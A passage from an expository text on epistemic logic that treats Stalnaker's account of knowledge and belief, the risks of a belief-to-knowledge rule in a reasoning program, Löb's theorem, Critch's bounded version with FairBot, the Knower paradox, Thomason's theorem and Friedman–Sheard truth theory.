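The philosopher Robert Stalnaker kept both connecting principles and gave up axiom 5 for knowledge. He assumed only S4 for knowledge and D for belief, along with the principle that the agent knows which beliefs it has and which it lacks. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) explains that belief then satisfies KD45 and that Bφ is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ. For example, an agent believes that the door is locked exactly when it can't rule out that it knows the door is locked.

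Each half of the equivalence has a short proof. If the agent believes φ, it believes that it knows φ, so by D it does not believe that it does not know φ. Since it believes whatever it knows, it also does not know that it does not know φ. Conversely, if the agent does not believe φ, it knows that it does not believe φ. It also knows that it believes whatever it knows, so it knows that it does not know φ.

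Adding a knowledge relation to the two-world model is enough to represent this. In this relation, w sees both w and v, and v sees only itself. At w the agent does not know that the door is locked, because the door is unlocked there. It also does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because w sees v, where the agent does know that the door is locked. At w it therefore falsely believes that the door is locked, so belief and knowledge remain distinct.

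The logic of knowledge in this system is slightly stronger than S4. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024), which formalises the system in a proof assistant, identifies this logic as S4.2, or S4 plus the axiom ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ. The axiom means that if an agent cannot rule out that it knows φ, then it knows that it does not know ¬φ.

The belief-to-knowledge rule is still unsafe after Stalnaker's change. Belief still satisfies KD45, so B(Bφ → φ) remains a theorem, and the rule then gives Bφ → φ, which is axiom T for belief. An agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ. By T that belief must be true, so the agent does know φ, and belief again collapses into knowledge.

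The principle Bφ → BKφ also suits only belief that amounts to certainty, since someone who thinks it will probably rain need not believe that she knows it will. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* keeps KD45 for belief but splits Stalnaker's notion of knowledge in two. Knowledge proper, such as what an agent has established by a measurement, satisfies S5, while "knowability", roughly what some measurement could establish, satisfies S4.

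Stalnaker's system defines belief in terms of knowledge but does not allow the reverse. *Defining knowledge in terms of belief* shows that no set of knowledge axioms contained in S5 makes knowledge explicitly definable in terms of belief. An agent therefore cannot use such a definition to pick out which of its beliefs are knowledge before it applies the rule.

### From revisable belief to fixed premise

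In the two-world model, the agent already believes that the door is locked, and using the rule changes only how it stores that belief. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) describes an agent's beliefs as a machine with two operations. TELL gives the machine a sentence, and ASK checks whether it believes one. The machine's belief set contains the sentences for which ASK returns yes, and is distinct from its internal state. One of the paper's conditions is that TELLing the machine something it already believes must not change its belief set. Doing so may still change the internal state, which can affect what the machine believes later.

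Suppose the house program stores "the sensor reads locked" and "if the sensor reads locked, the door is locked". It believes that the door is locked because it can derive this from the two sentences. It then derives "I believe that the door is locked" and applies the rule, which stores "the door is locked" as a separate entry. Its belief set is the same as before. Later, a technician finds that the sensor is stuck, and the program deletes the conditional. It would now stop believing that the door is locked, but the separate entry preserves the belief, and nothing in the knowledge base records that it came from the sensor.

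The entry can also affect how the program treats new evidence. If the hall camera shows an open door, the program can combine the picture with the settled premise "the door is locked" and deduce that the camera is faulty. If it stores that conclusion as settled, it will disregard the next picture too. A program that treated "the door is locked" as a revisable belief could have weighed the sensor against the camera.

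In Wampler-Doty's logic, each agent has a basis of beliefs from which its other beliefs follow. A belief is "possibly grounded" if it follows from some part of the basis that contains only truths. An agent may discover that one of its arguments for φ used a false premise and still have another argument whose premises are all true. If the knowledge base contains only φ, the agent cannot check whether it has such an argument.

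### A hundred beliefs

Suppose the program has 100 beliefs, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The program derives an accurate report of each belief, "I believe that p", and uses the rule to infer p. On average, five of the 100 conclusions will be false. The chance that all of them are true is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%.

| Entries used as premises | Chance that all are true |
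|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

A plan that depends on 14 of these entries is more likely than not to have a false premise. For all 100 to be true with 95% probability, each would have to be about 99.95% likely. Because the deduction engine treats every entry as settled, it can also combine them into a single statement that all 100 are true and use that as a premise, even though it is almost certainly false.

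Axiom K already has a similar effect on belief, since a KD45 agent that believes each of the 100 sentences also believes their conjunction. "Believes" in KD45 therefore cannot mean "considers at least 95% likely". An agent that needs to track likelihood has to use credences, which are numerical degrees of belief.

If the beliefs were not independent, the expected number of errors would still be five, but the chance of no errors would change. If all 100 beliefs came from a single sensor that either works perfectly or gets everything wrong, there would be a 95% chance that all of them were true and a 5% chance that all of them were false.

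A knowledge base with 95 correct entries out of 100 may be good enough for deciding which lights to switch off. It is less reassuring if one of the entries is "the gas is off", because nothing in the knowledge base shows which five are wrong.

### When the report itself is wrong

In KD45, an agent cannot report "I believe φ" unless it believes φ, but an actual program can. Suppose a program accepts "the door is locked" at ten o'clock and logs the belief. At eleven it learns that the sensor is stuck and deletes the belief, but not the log entry. At noon it reads the log, derives "I believe the door is locked" and applies the rule. The report is out of date, so the rule restores a belief that the program had good reason to drop. Even if the program deletes the belief again, the same thing will happen the next time it reads the log entry and applies the rule.

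Checking the machine's beliefs after the rule has run may miss this mistake, because using the rule makes the report true. Kaplan and Schubert describe a machine that, when TELLed "I believe φ", also TELLs itself φ. This ensures that BBφ → Bφ holds by changing the machine's beliefs to match its report. The machine can avoid relying on old reports by working out afresh whether it believes φ, as Lakemeyer and Levesque's agent does.

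Reports about missing beliefs can also go out of date. A machine that satisfies axiom 5 and has no opinion about the door believes "I do not believe the door is locked". If it later learns that the door is locked, it must retract that report. If it has already used the rule to store the report as a settled premise, its knowledge base will conflict with its new belief. Kaplan and Schubert found that axiom 5 is incompatible with one of their conditions for predicting another agent's beliefs by simulation. That condition requires that one can produce any belief set by adding sentences to the machine's initial state without making it retract anything.

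Faulty deduction is another source of false reports. Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (July 2026) models agents whose reasoning may be incomplete or incorrect. Each agent has a belief base, which is the set of sentences it stores, and a function that gives everything the agent can derive from a set of sentences. The function's output must include its input, adding sentences to the input must never remove conclusions, and applying the function to its own output must add nothing. The function need not follow the laws of logic, so an agent may derive "I believe φ" without being able to derive φ. For example, it may wrongly infer from any log entry about the door that it believes the door is locked. If it applies the rule to this report, it adds "the door is locked", which it neither stored nor could otherwise derive.

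Faulty deduction can also lead to an accurate report of a false belief. In one of Gutsche's examples, someone pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends €100 a year on purchases, and concludes that the subscription saves money. The subscription saves €100 a year but costs €120. The report "I believe the subscription saves me money" is accurate, but someone applying the rule would treat the mistaken conclusion as a settled premise.

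The results about KD45 do not automatically apply to agents with limited reasoning. Gutsche shows that standard possible-worlds models fit only agents whose deduction is complete, so the argument that adds a world to a model is not available for agents with limited reasoning. Williamson (1993) makes the same point about logics of bounded rationality in *Some admissible rules in nonnormal modal systems* and uses syntactic methods to study which rules are admissible in those logics.

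An agent with incomplete deduction may also have contradictory beliefs without noticing. Gutsche's example is Alice, who finds a restaurant cheap and thinks that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She believes that if she finds a restaurant cheap, Bob does too, but she has learned from experience that if Bob calls a restaurant cheap, she finds it expensive. These four beliefs are inconsistent, but Alice does not notice because she asks separately how she would classify the restaurant and how Bob would. She concludes that it is not expensive by her own standards and that Bob finds it cheap, but never combines the two conclusions.

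Suppose Alice now uses the rule to enter "Bob finds the restaurant cheap" in a knowledge base that all her reasoning can draw on. From this and her experience of Bob, she can infer that she finds the restaurant expensive, which contradicts what she already believes. If she stores all these beliefs as settled premises, a complete deduction engine will derive every sentence from them. This can happen even though all her reports about her beliefs are accurate.

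Exposing the contradiction could help Alice if she can still revise the beliefs that led to it. Gutsche cites experiments with agents that each classified objects in their own way and used correspondences to interpret one another's classifications. The agents revised these correspondences when communication failed. Their beliefs always became consistent as long as each agent eventually used all its correspondences, and they did not need to detect the original inconsistency. They could not have made these corrections if they had stored the correspondences as fixed premises.

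## What follows when the agent knows it uses the rule

In the examples so far, every contradiction started from something false, such as a false axiom, a corrupted log entry or Alice's beliefs about Bob. An agent can also reach a contradiction from true premises and accurate reports if its description of how it reasons includes the belief-to-knowledge rule. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

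### Löb's theorem

Suppose a theory T proves □A → A, "if A is provable in T, then A". The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T then proves A itself. So T can prove that its proofs of A are trustworthy only if it can prove A anyway.

The philosopher Graham Priest explains in an essay for Inference (2021) that Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence that states its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H that states its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Löb's theorem shows that T proves H, because T proves □H → H. Without the theorem, it seems that H could equally well be true and provable or false and unprovable.

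The proof uses necessitation, axiom K in the form □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), and axiom 4 in the form □φ → □□φ. Logicians call these three properties of □ the derivability conditions. The proof also uses a self-referential sentence. For any sentence A, Gödel's method gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A). In words, L is "If L is provable, then A". T proves each line of the following table.

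| Line | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | This is the assumption: if A has a proof, A is true |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → A) | This is how L was constructed |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Necessitation: T proves one half of line 2, so it proves that this half is provable |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | Axiom K: if L has a proof, so does "if L is provable, then A" |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Axiom K again: if "L is provable" also has a proof, then A has one |
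| 6 | □L → □□L | Axiom 4: if L has a proof, then "L is provable" has one |
| 7 | □L → □A | Lines 5 and 6: if L has a proof, A has one |
| 8 | □L → A | Lines 7 and 1: if L has a proof, A is true |
| 9 | L | Line 2: L is equivalent to line 8, which T has just proved |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation: T has proved L, so it proves that L is provable |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

The proof uses the assumption about A only at line 8, and no line uses any evidence for A. *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan's 1987 book of logic puzzles, illustrates the theorem with a doctor who tells a patient, "If you believe that the cure will work, then it will." If the patient trusts the doctor, satisfies the derivability conditions and has a sentence like L available, he will come to believe that the cure will work without learning anything else about it.

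### Self-trust and consistency

The self-trust schema supplies □A → A for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, if a theory T satisfies the derivability conditions and proves this schema about itself, it proves every sentence and is therefore inconsistent. The instance where A is ⊥ is enough to make T inconsistent. That instance, □⊥ → ⊥, is equivalent to "T is consistent", and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. nLab's *Löb's theorem* derives Gödel's result in the same way, from the axiom □(□A → A) → □A.

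Every instance of the schema is nevertheless true of PA, and adding local reflection to PA causes no contradiction unless □ also covers proofs that use the new axioms. Requiring more introspection before trusting a conclusion does not help. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) shows that adding only □□A → A to PA, so that an agent relies on A when it has proved that A is provable, has exactly the same effect as adding □A → A. The same is true for any larger number of boxes.

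Priest instead considers giving up a part of ordinary logic called contraction. Lines 5 and 6 of the proof give □L → (□L → □A), and line 7 uses contraction to merge the two occurrences of □L into one. The same step occurs in Curry's paradox, which uses truth where Löb's proof uses provability. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then A". If every sentence is true exactly when things are as it states, similar reasoning proves A, whatever A is. Logicians usually respond by restricting that principle about truth. Priest objects that the corresponding principle for provability, □A → A, needs no restriction, because all its instances are true. He thinks an axiom system for arithmetic should be able to include them.

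According to Inference, such systems exist. They prove every truth of arithmetic and every instance of □A → A, along with some contradictions. They avoid proving every sentence by giving up the inference from "B" and "not B, or A" to "A". This would seriously limit the house program, which could no longer deduce that the door is locked from "the alarm is on" and "the alarm is off or the door is locked".

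The result also affects KD45. This logic satisfies the three derivability conditions with B in place of □, and its axiom D makes B⊥ → ⊥ a theorem. If an agent's language contains a sentence like L for this B, Löb's theorem yields ⊥. Ahrenbach concludes that KD45 cannot describe agents who understand self-referential sentences, as most people do. The earlier results about KD45 remain correct for languages without such sentences.

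### PA cannot prove that the rule is safe

An agent with only the rule makes no general claim that its beliefs are true, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly. PA gains no theorems from the rule, because it is Σ1-sound. If PA could prove this about itself, it would prove □□φ → □φ for every φ, meaning that whenever "φ is provable" has a proof, φ has one too. It cannot prove this even when φ is ⊥:

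1. The sentence □□⊥ → □⊥ has the form □A → A, where A is □⊥.
2. If PA proved it, PA would also prove □⊥, by Löb's theorem.
3. PA is Σ1-sound, so □⊥ would be true and PA would prove ⊥.
4. PA is consistent, so it does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥.

The same argument works for every φ that PA does not prove. PA can therefore prove that the rule is harmless only for conclusions that it can prove without the rule.

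Visser and Zoethout prove a related result about what they call fast provability. A sentence is fast provable in T if one can derive it from T's axioms with any number of uses of the rule. For any consistent T, the weak arithmetic they use as a base theory cannot prove even that if ⊥ has a fast proof in T, it also has an ordinary one.

A stronger theory can prove that the rule is safe for PA. One such theory is PA plus the axioms □S → S for all Σ1 sentences S, where □ still means provability in PA. Since □φ is a Σ1 sentence, □□φ → □φ is one of these axioms. The stronger theory is also Σ1-sound, so the rule is safe for it too, but it cannot prove this about itself, for the same reason as PA. A designer can thus know that the rule adds nothing to an agent's beliefs, even though the agent can never find this out by reasoning correctly.

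### When the self-description includes the rule

In the safety argument for PA, □φ meant that φ was provable by PA's original rules. An agent that describes itself accurately would also count proofs that use the belief-to-knowledge rule. Let T′ be PA plus this rule, and let □′φ mean "φ is provable in T′". The rule of T′ goes from □′φ to φ, so proofs in T′ are defined using □′, which is itself defined using those proofs. Gödel's method of self-reference makes this definition possible.

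T′ proves every sentence. To see this, let ψ be any sentence, true or false, and let □ still mean provability in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves □′ψ. This proof is also a T′ proof, because T′ contains PA. The rule allows one more line, ψ, which makes it a T′ proof of ψ. So □′ψ is true.
2. Step 1 concerns only how to add a line to a finite list of formulas, and PA can carry out this reasoning. PA therefore proves □(□′ψ) → □′ψ.
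3. This sentence has the form □A → A, where A is □′ψ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □′ψ.
4. T′ therefore proves □′ψ, and one use of the rule gives ψ.

Everything before the last line of this derivation is a theorem of PA, and all of PA's theorems are true. The report □′ψ is also true, since T′ proves ψ. The agent ends up believing every sentence, including "0 = 1", after using the rule only once, even though it started from no false premise and made no false report about itself.

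Accurate self-reports made the rule safe for PA because a true report □φ meant that φ had a proof without the rule. A true report □′ψ means only that ψ has a proof in T′, which may use the rule. If ψ is false, every T′ proof of ψ must use the rule. The proof that makes the report □′ψ true consists of a proof of □′ψ, followed by a use of the rule to get ψ.

The argument also applies to the house program, if we count the program as believing whatever it can derive and its description of itself includes the rule. Löb's theorem uses a sentence L, which in this case is "If PA proves L, I believe that the door is locked." The program first supposes that PA proves L. Then PA also proves that it proves L, so it proves "I believe that the door is locked". From that report, the rule lets the program add "the door is locked", so the program does believe it. The program has therefore shown that if PA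 proves L, it believes that the door is locked, which is L itself. This proof uses only PA, so PA proves L. The program concludes that it believes the door is locked, and it applies the rule to add "the door is locked". It has not checked the log or the sensor, and the same reasoning would have led it to "the door is not locked".

The program would have been safe using the same rule with an outdated self-description that covered only PA's original rules. The reports it derived from PA would then be about PA's proofs, so the rule would add no new theorems. The trouble comes from combining the rule with a complete description of the agent that uses it. Nuprl's numbered version of the rule blocks step 1 because each use of the rule can refer only to proofs whose own uses of it have smaller numbers.

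### Smullyan's reasoners

*Forever Undecided* studies the same phenomena with reasoners in place of theories. Smullyan's reasoners of type 4 reason by propositional logic and satisfy the three derivability conditions, with B for □. He classifies reasoners further by how they regard their own beliefs:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Normal | If it believes p, it believes Bp |
| Stable | If it believes Bp, it believes p |
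| Conceited | It believes Bp → p for every p |
| Modest | It believes Bp → p only when it believes p |
| Reflexive | For every q, there is some p for which it believes p ↔ (Bp → q) |

A reflexive reasoner has a sentence like L for every q. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. *Forever Undecided* also proves the converse, and shows that a reasoner of type 4 is modest exactly when it believes it is modest. Smullyan calls such a reasoner type G, and PA is an example.

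Modesty restricts what a reasoner can believe about itself. A consistent reasoner of type G cannot believe ¬Bp, that it does not believe p, for any sentence p. If it does believe p, then ¬Bp is false and believing it would lead to a contradiction. But the reasoner cannot believe ¬Bp even when it is true. An inconsistent reasoner of this type believes everything, so a reasoner that believed ¬Bp could deduce that it was consistent. A modest reasoner that believes it is consistent is inconsistent. Axiom 5, by contrast, requires an agent that does not believe p to believe that it does not.

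Smullyan's result about stability is the closest parallel to the collapse of T′. Suppose a modest reasoner believes that it is stable, meaning that it believes BBp → Bp for every p. It then believes BB⊥ → B⊥, which has the form Bq → q, where q is B⊥. Because the reasoner is modest, it also believes B⊥. If it is stable, it then believes ⊥. A modest reasoner that believes it is stable is therefore either unstable or inconsistent.

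So the reasoners that cannot believe in their own stability are exactly those that are modest, stable and consistent. A reasoner that lacks any one of these properties may have the belief:

| Reasoner | Modest | Stable | Consistent | Believes it is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD45 agent without self-referential sentences | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| T′ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
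| PA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The KD45 agent is conceited, since it believes Bφ → φ for every φ. PA + ¬Con(PA), the earlier example of a consistent theory that the rule makes inconsistent, proves that it proves every sentence, so it also proves every instance of □□φ → □φ. The rule makes T′ stable, and T′ can prove this because its definition includes the rule. Of the three modest reasoners in the table, the rule is safe for only one, and that one cannot prove this. An agent's own proof that the rule is safe is therefore poor evidence.

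PA also cannot prove or disprove its own consistency. *Forever Undecided* shows that a consistent, stable reasoner of type G can never believe that it is consistent, because it is modest. It can never believe that it is inconsistent (B⊥) either, because stability would then lead it to believe ⊥.

Smullyan also describes a condition, ω-consistency, under which a complete log guarantees stability. An immortal reasoner has a complete log if it works out, for each day and each sentence, whether it believed that sentence on that day. If such a reasoner believes "on some day I believe p" but never believes p, it will also believe, for each particular day, that it did not believe p on that day. Logicians call a reasoner with such a combination of beliefs ω-inconsistent, and one without any ω-consistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) has such a combination about code numbers. Smullyan compares this to holding a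 cheque payable "at some bank" in a world with infinitely many banks, all of which refuse it.

A reasoner that keeps such records and is ω-consistent must therefore be stable. If it is also modest and able to follow this argument, it cannot prove that it is ω-consistent, since it would then prove that it is stable.

### Do limits on proof length help?

Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs. A real program can search only proofs up to some length, so a designer might hope to avoid the problem by including this limit in the program's description of itself. Let □ₙφ mean "φ has a proof of at most n characters".

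For any fixed n, PA proves □ₙφ → φ for every φ. There are only finitely many texts of n characters or fewer, and PA can check them all. If one is a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and if none is, PA proves that □ₙφ is false. The conditional follows in both cases. Trusting a single given proof is safe for the same reason, and *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* confirms that this kind of trust is strictly weaker than □φ → φ.

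However, this method checks every text up to the limit. Even with a two-character alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of length 1,000. A program with a limit of 1,000 could not carry out the proof that its own proofs are trustworthy. It would need a general argument that works for every limit at once, and a version of Löb's theorem applies to such arguments.

Critch (2016) proved this version, the parametric bounded Löb theorem. It concerns a statement p[k] about a number k, and a limit f(k) that grows with k. Suppose a single proof in the system shows, for all sufficiently large k, that p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

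The theorem needs a bounded form of necessitation. If φ has a proof of m characters, then "φ has a proof of at most m characters" must itself have a proof of at most E(m) characters, where E gives the length needed to write out the check. The limit f(k) must also grow fast enough that, for every constant c, it exceeds E(c · lg k) once k is large. Here lg k is the logarithm to base 2, roughly the number of binary digits in k.

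The logarithm appears because the system proves the self-referential sentence for all large k at once. To obtain the sentence for a particular k, it only has to write that number into the general proof, which takes about lg k digits. When k is large enough, the system can describe and check the resulting proof within its limit, so raising the limit makes Löb's argument easier to carry out. Suppose E(m) is m² and c is 100. When k is a million, lg k is about 20 and the check may take 2,000², or four million, characters, which is more than the limit of k characters. When k is a billion, lg k is about 30 and the check takes nine million characters, which is well within the limit.

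Critch applied the theorem to programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, up to a given length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If two copies of FairBot play each other, a short enough proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate. The theorem implies that they cooperate once the length limit is large enough. Earlier programs cooperated by checking that the opponent's code was identical to their own, so a trivial difference in the code could prevent cooperation. Critch found that cooperation based on Löb's theorem depends much less on how the opponent is written.

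Critch (2019) writes in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* that the result applies to theorem provers and to formal verification software, which checks that programs meet their specifications. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he writes that he suspects similar behaviour could occur in reasoning systems that do not use formal logic, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also does not settle what happens below k̂. The conclusion may not hold for an agent with a small enough limit, but its designer would have to work out the threshold for that system to be sure.

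The theorem also shows that a length limit alone does not stop T′ from deriving every sentence. Let p[k] be the report "I can derive ψ in at most k characters", where derivations may use the rule, and suppose the rule now goes from p[k] to ψ. If PA proves p[k] in slightly fewer than k characters, adding one use of the rule gives a derivation of ψ in at most k characters, so p[k] is true. PA can prove this conditional for all k at once. For any reasonable E, such as m², Critch's theorem then gives p[k] for every k above the threshold, and the rule gives ψ. As before, ψ can be any sentence, and the report is true.

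A different restriction does work: the agent may use the rule only when k is no larger than the number of characters it has already used to derive the report. Each use then relies on a derivation shorter than the one that contains it. Any use inside that derivation relies on a still shorter one, so the chain must end in a proof that does not use the rule. Since PA's reports are true, every conclusion was already a theorem of PA. But this restriction removes the rule's practical advantage, because a short report can no longer replace an enormous proof, as it did in Solovay's example.

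## Sentences that refer to the agent's own knowledge

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referential sentence such as L. Arithmetic always provides one, but KD45 and S5 do not. Whether an agent's language contains such sentences depends mainly on how the language expresses "I know that".

### Operators and predicates

In the epistemic logics above, K and B are operators, which attach to a sentence to form a longer one, as "not" does. A predicate, such as "is locked", attaches to a name. If K is a predicate, the house program reports that it knows the door is locked by applying K to a name of the sentence "the door is locked", such as its code number. Kφ is then short for "K applies to the name of φ".

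Bolander (2003) argues in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* that an agent needs the predicate to make general statements about what it knows. A variable can replace a name but not a sentence, so "some of my beliefs are false" has a direct translation only if belief is a predicate. In one of his examples, a program called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to gather information about cool jazz. Ole learns from their reports that Bill has visited every site Sue visited. It infers that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows, so it questions only Bill and gives Sue a new task. If knowledge were an operator, the designer would have to foresee this case and add a separate "knows more than" operator with its own axioms.

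The disadvantage of the predicate is that Gödel's method then yields a sentence g equivalent to "I do not know g". Let A(x) be the formula "I do not know the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code number x". Let a be the code number of A(x), and let g be A(a), the result of putting a into A(x). The formula with code number a is A(x), and putting a into it gives g, so g refers to itself. The equivalence g ↔ ¬Kg is provable in arithmetic.

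An operator language does not guarantee that there is a sentence g equivalent to ¬Kg, because no formula can contain itself and the language has no names for formulas. A designer can still introduce g, either by adding g ↔ ¬Kg as an axiom or by adding ways to name formulas and substitute into them. Bolander notes that operators then have the same problems as predicates.

An agent can also form a self-referential sentence by accident. Bolander describes a robot that has to move a striped block it has never heard of. To realise that it should ask for help, it needs the thought "I know nothing about the striped block". Suppose the robot counts any sentence containing the block's name as being about the block. Then this thought is about the block too. If the robot knows the thought, the thought is true, so the robot knows nothing about the block and therefore does not know the thought. Avoiding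 this contradiction requires a more careful definition of "about".

### The Knower paradox

Suppose that K satisfies axiom T, Kφ → φ, which epistemic logicians also call Truth, and that necessitation applies to K. If the language contains g, these two principles lead to a contradiction:

| Line | Derived sentence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g ↔ ¬Kg | This is how g was constructed |
| 2 | Kg → g | Truth |
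| 3 | Kg → ¬Kg | Lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | ¬Kg | Line 3: Kg implies its own negation, so it is false |
| 5 | g | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Kg | Necessitation, applied to line 5 |

Line 6 contradicts line 4. The argument uses neither axiom K nor axiom 4, both of which Löb's theorem requires. It applies only to the agent that g describes. A second agent can follow lines 1 to 5 and know g, since g is not about what the second agent knows.

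Gorbow's *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) credits this version to a 1963 paper by Richard Montague. David Kaplan and Montague published the original paradox in 1960, using a sentence k equivalent to K¬k, "I know that k is false". *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) presents this original paradox as the zero-day case of the surprise examination, a puzzle in which a teacher announces that a test will fall on a day the pupils cannot predict.

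Besides Truth, Kaplan and Montague assumed only that the agent knows every instance of Truth and whatever Peano arithmetic can derive from something it knows. They did not assume necessitation for every theorem. If k were true, the agent would know ¬k, so by Truth ¬k would be true. Hence k is false. This reasoning uses just one instance of Truth, K¬k → ¬k. The agent knows that instance, and arithmetic derives ¬k from it, so the agent knows ¬k. But that makes k true, which is a contradiction.

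### Thomason's theorem for belief

Truth is not a plausible axiom for belief, since beliefs can be false. In 1980 the philosopher Richmond Thomason showed that belief leads to a similar problem without it. In Bolander's version, the agent meets five conditions:

- It believes every theorem of a weak arithmetic.
- Its beliefs satisfy axiom K.
- It believes Bφ → φ for every φ.
- It satisfies axiom 4, so if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
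- It satisfies axiom D, so it never believes both a sentence and its negation.

Let b be a sentence for which b ↔ ¬Bb is a theorem of arithmetic. The agent believes this theorem, and it believes Bb → b because it trusts its own beliefs. Together these imply ¬Bb, so by axiom K the agent believes ¬Bb. From ¬Bb and the theorem, it concludes b. By axiom 4 it then believes Bb. It now believes both Bb and ¬Bb, which violates axiom D.

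If we drop D, the theory describing the agent is consistent, but the agent believes every sentence. Dropping the agent's belief in its own reliability does not help if the agent satisfies axiom 5, because KD45 is also inconsistent with sentences like b.

### Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics

Thomason's theorem and Löb's theorem both use axiom 4. Ahrenbach gives it up, along with axiom 5, in two logics of knowledge and belief that he calls Löb-safe. He means that for each operator that satisfies D, at least one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem fails. The two logics differ only in the last axiom:

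| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Axiom K, Truth and necessitation |
| Belief | Axiom K and axiom D |
| Knowledge and belief | Kφ → Bφ |
| First logic: Reasonable Belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ |
| Second logic: Supported Belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ |

Reasonable Belief means that an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it doesn't know φ. This condition is demanding because it excludes anyone who believes that it will rain but thinks she doesn't know it. Supported Belief allows this, provided that she does not *know* that she doesn't know it. Supported Belief is the weaker condition, since an agent believes whatever it knows.

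Ahrenbach chose these conditions in place of Stalnaker's principle Bφ → BKφ, which would restore axiom 4 for belief. Under that principle, an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, and therefore that it believes φ. Reasonable Belief doesn't have this consequence. Ahrenbach gives a model in which an agent believes φ without believing that it believes φ, so the step from □L to □□L in the proof of Löb's theorem is not available.

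This does not protect either logic from the Knower paradox, which never uses axiom 4. Ahrenbach holds that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, and he says these can be about knowledge as easily as belief. His own standard therefore allows line 1 of the paradox. Line 2 is his Truth axiom, lines 3 to 5 use only propositional logic, and line 6 is his necessitation rule for K. Both logics are therefore inconsistent once they contain g.

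Line 6 uses necessitation, which applies only to theorems, so line 5 must be a theorem. It is one when K is a predicate, because arithmetic then proves line 1. If line 1 merely happened to be true, line 5 would not be a theorem. For example, if the door is locked and the agent doesn't know it, then "the door is locked" and "I do not know that the door is locked" are both true, so they are equivalent, but no paradox follows. Ahrenbach's derivation of Löb's theorem also puts the self-referential equivalence inside □, which treats it as something the agent already knows or believes.

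Alexander and Pedersen (2023) confirm this for operators with a theorem in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*. They add "I know that this sentence is false" as an axiom to a propositional logic in which K satisfies axiom K, Truth and a form of necessitation that covers the new axiom, and derive a contradiction. Ahrenbach's knowledge operator has all these properties.

Ahrenbach's logics are consistent without such sentences, but so is S5, which he rejects. A model with a single world, accessible from itself, shows this. If K and B both use this accessibility relation, then Kφ and Bφ are true exactly when φ is, and every axiom of S5 and of Ahrenbach's logics holds. No sentence φ in this model can be equivalent to ¬Kφ, since φ would then be equivalent to its own negation. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, points out that reading K as truth gives a model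 when K is an operator, but not when it is a predicate.

Ahrenbach also argues that epistemic logicians already use self-reference when they define common knowledge of φ as a condition C that holds exactly when φ is true and everyone knows C. But this self-reference is harmless, because in any possible-worlds model C holds at a world if φ is true there and at every world reachable from it through the agents' relations. The definition of g also contains a negation, and no S5 model has a sentence equivalent to "I do not know it" at every world. So the use of common knowledge does not show that an epistemic logic must contain g.

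### Why the rules are consistent for truth

In a language with self-referential sentences, the belief-to-knowledge rule can be consistent even though the self-trust schema is not, as truth predicates show. Let Tφ mean "φ is true". Gödel's method gives a sentence λ, the liar, with λ ↔ ¬Tλ. The Knower paradox works for T as it does for K, so no consistent theory of this kind can have both the axiom Tφ → φ and necessitation for T.

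In 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard described a theory, now called FS, that allows inferring Tφ from a derived φ, and φ from a derived Tφ. The second rule is the belief-to-knowledge rule with T in place of B. FS also has axioms that relate the truth of a complex sentence to the truth of simpler ones. For example, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not true, and "every number has property P" is true exactly when every sentence of the form "n has P" is true.

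FS is consistent, so it proves neither λ nor ¬λ. If it proved λ, necessitation would give Tλ, but λ also gives ¬Tλ. If it proved ¬λ, it would prove Tλ, and the second rule would give λ. Replacing either rule with an axiom would allow reasoning from λ or ¬λ as a supposition, which leads to a contradiction. For instance, φ → Tφ would give λ → Tλ, which together with λ → ¬Tλ proves ¬λ. Then ¬λ gives Tλ, and the second rule gives λ, which contradicts ¬λ.

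As Gorbow explains, Volker Halbach proved that FS is consistent by using a process of repeated revision:

1. At stage 0, choose any set of sentences and read Tφ as "φ is in this set".
2. Collect all the sentences that are true on that reading. At stage 1, read Tφ as "φ is in the new set".
3. Continue in the same way, so that Tφ is true at each stage exactly when φ was true at the stage before.

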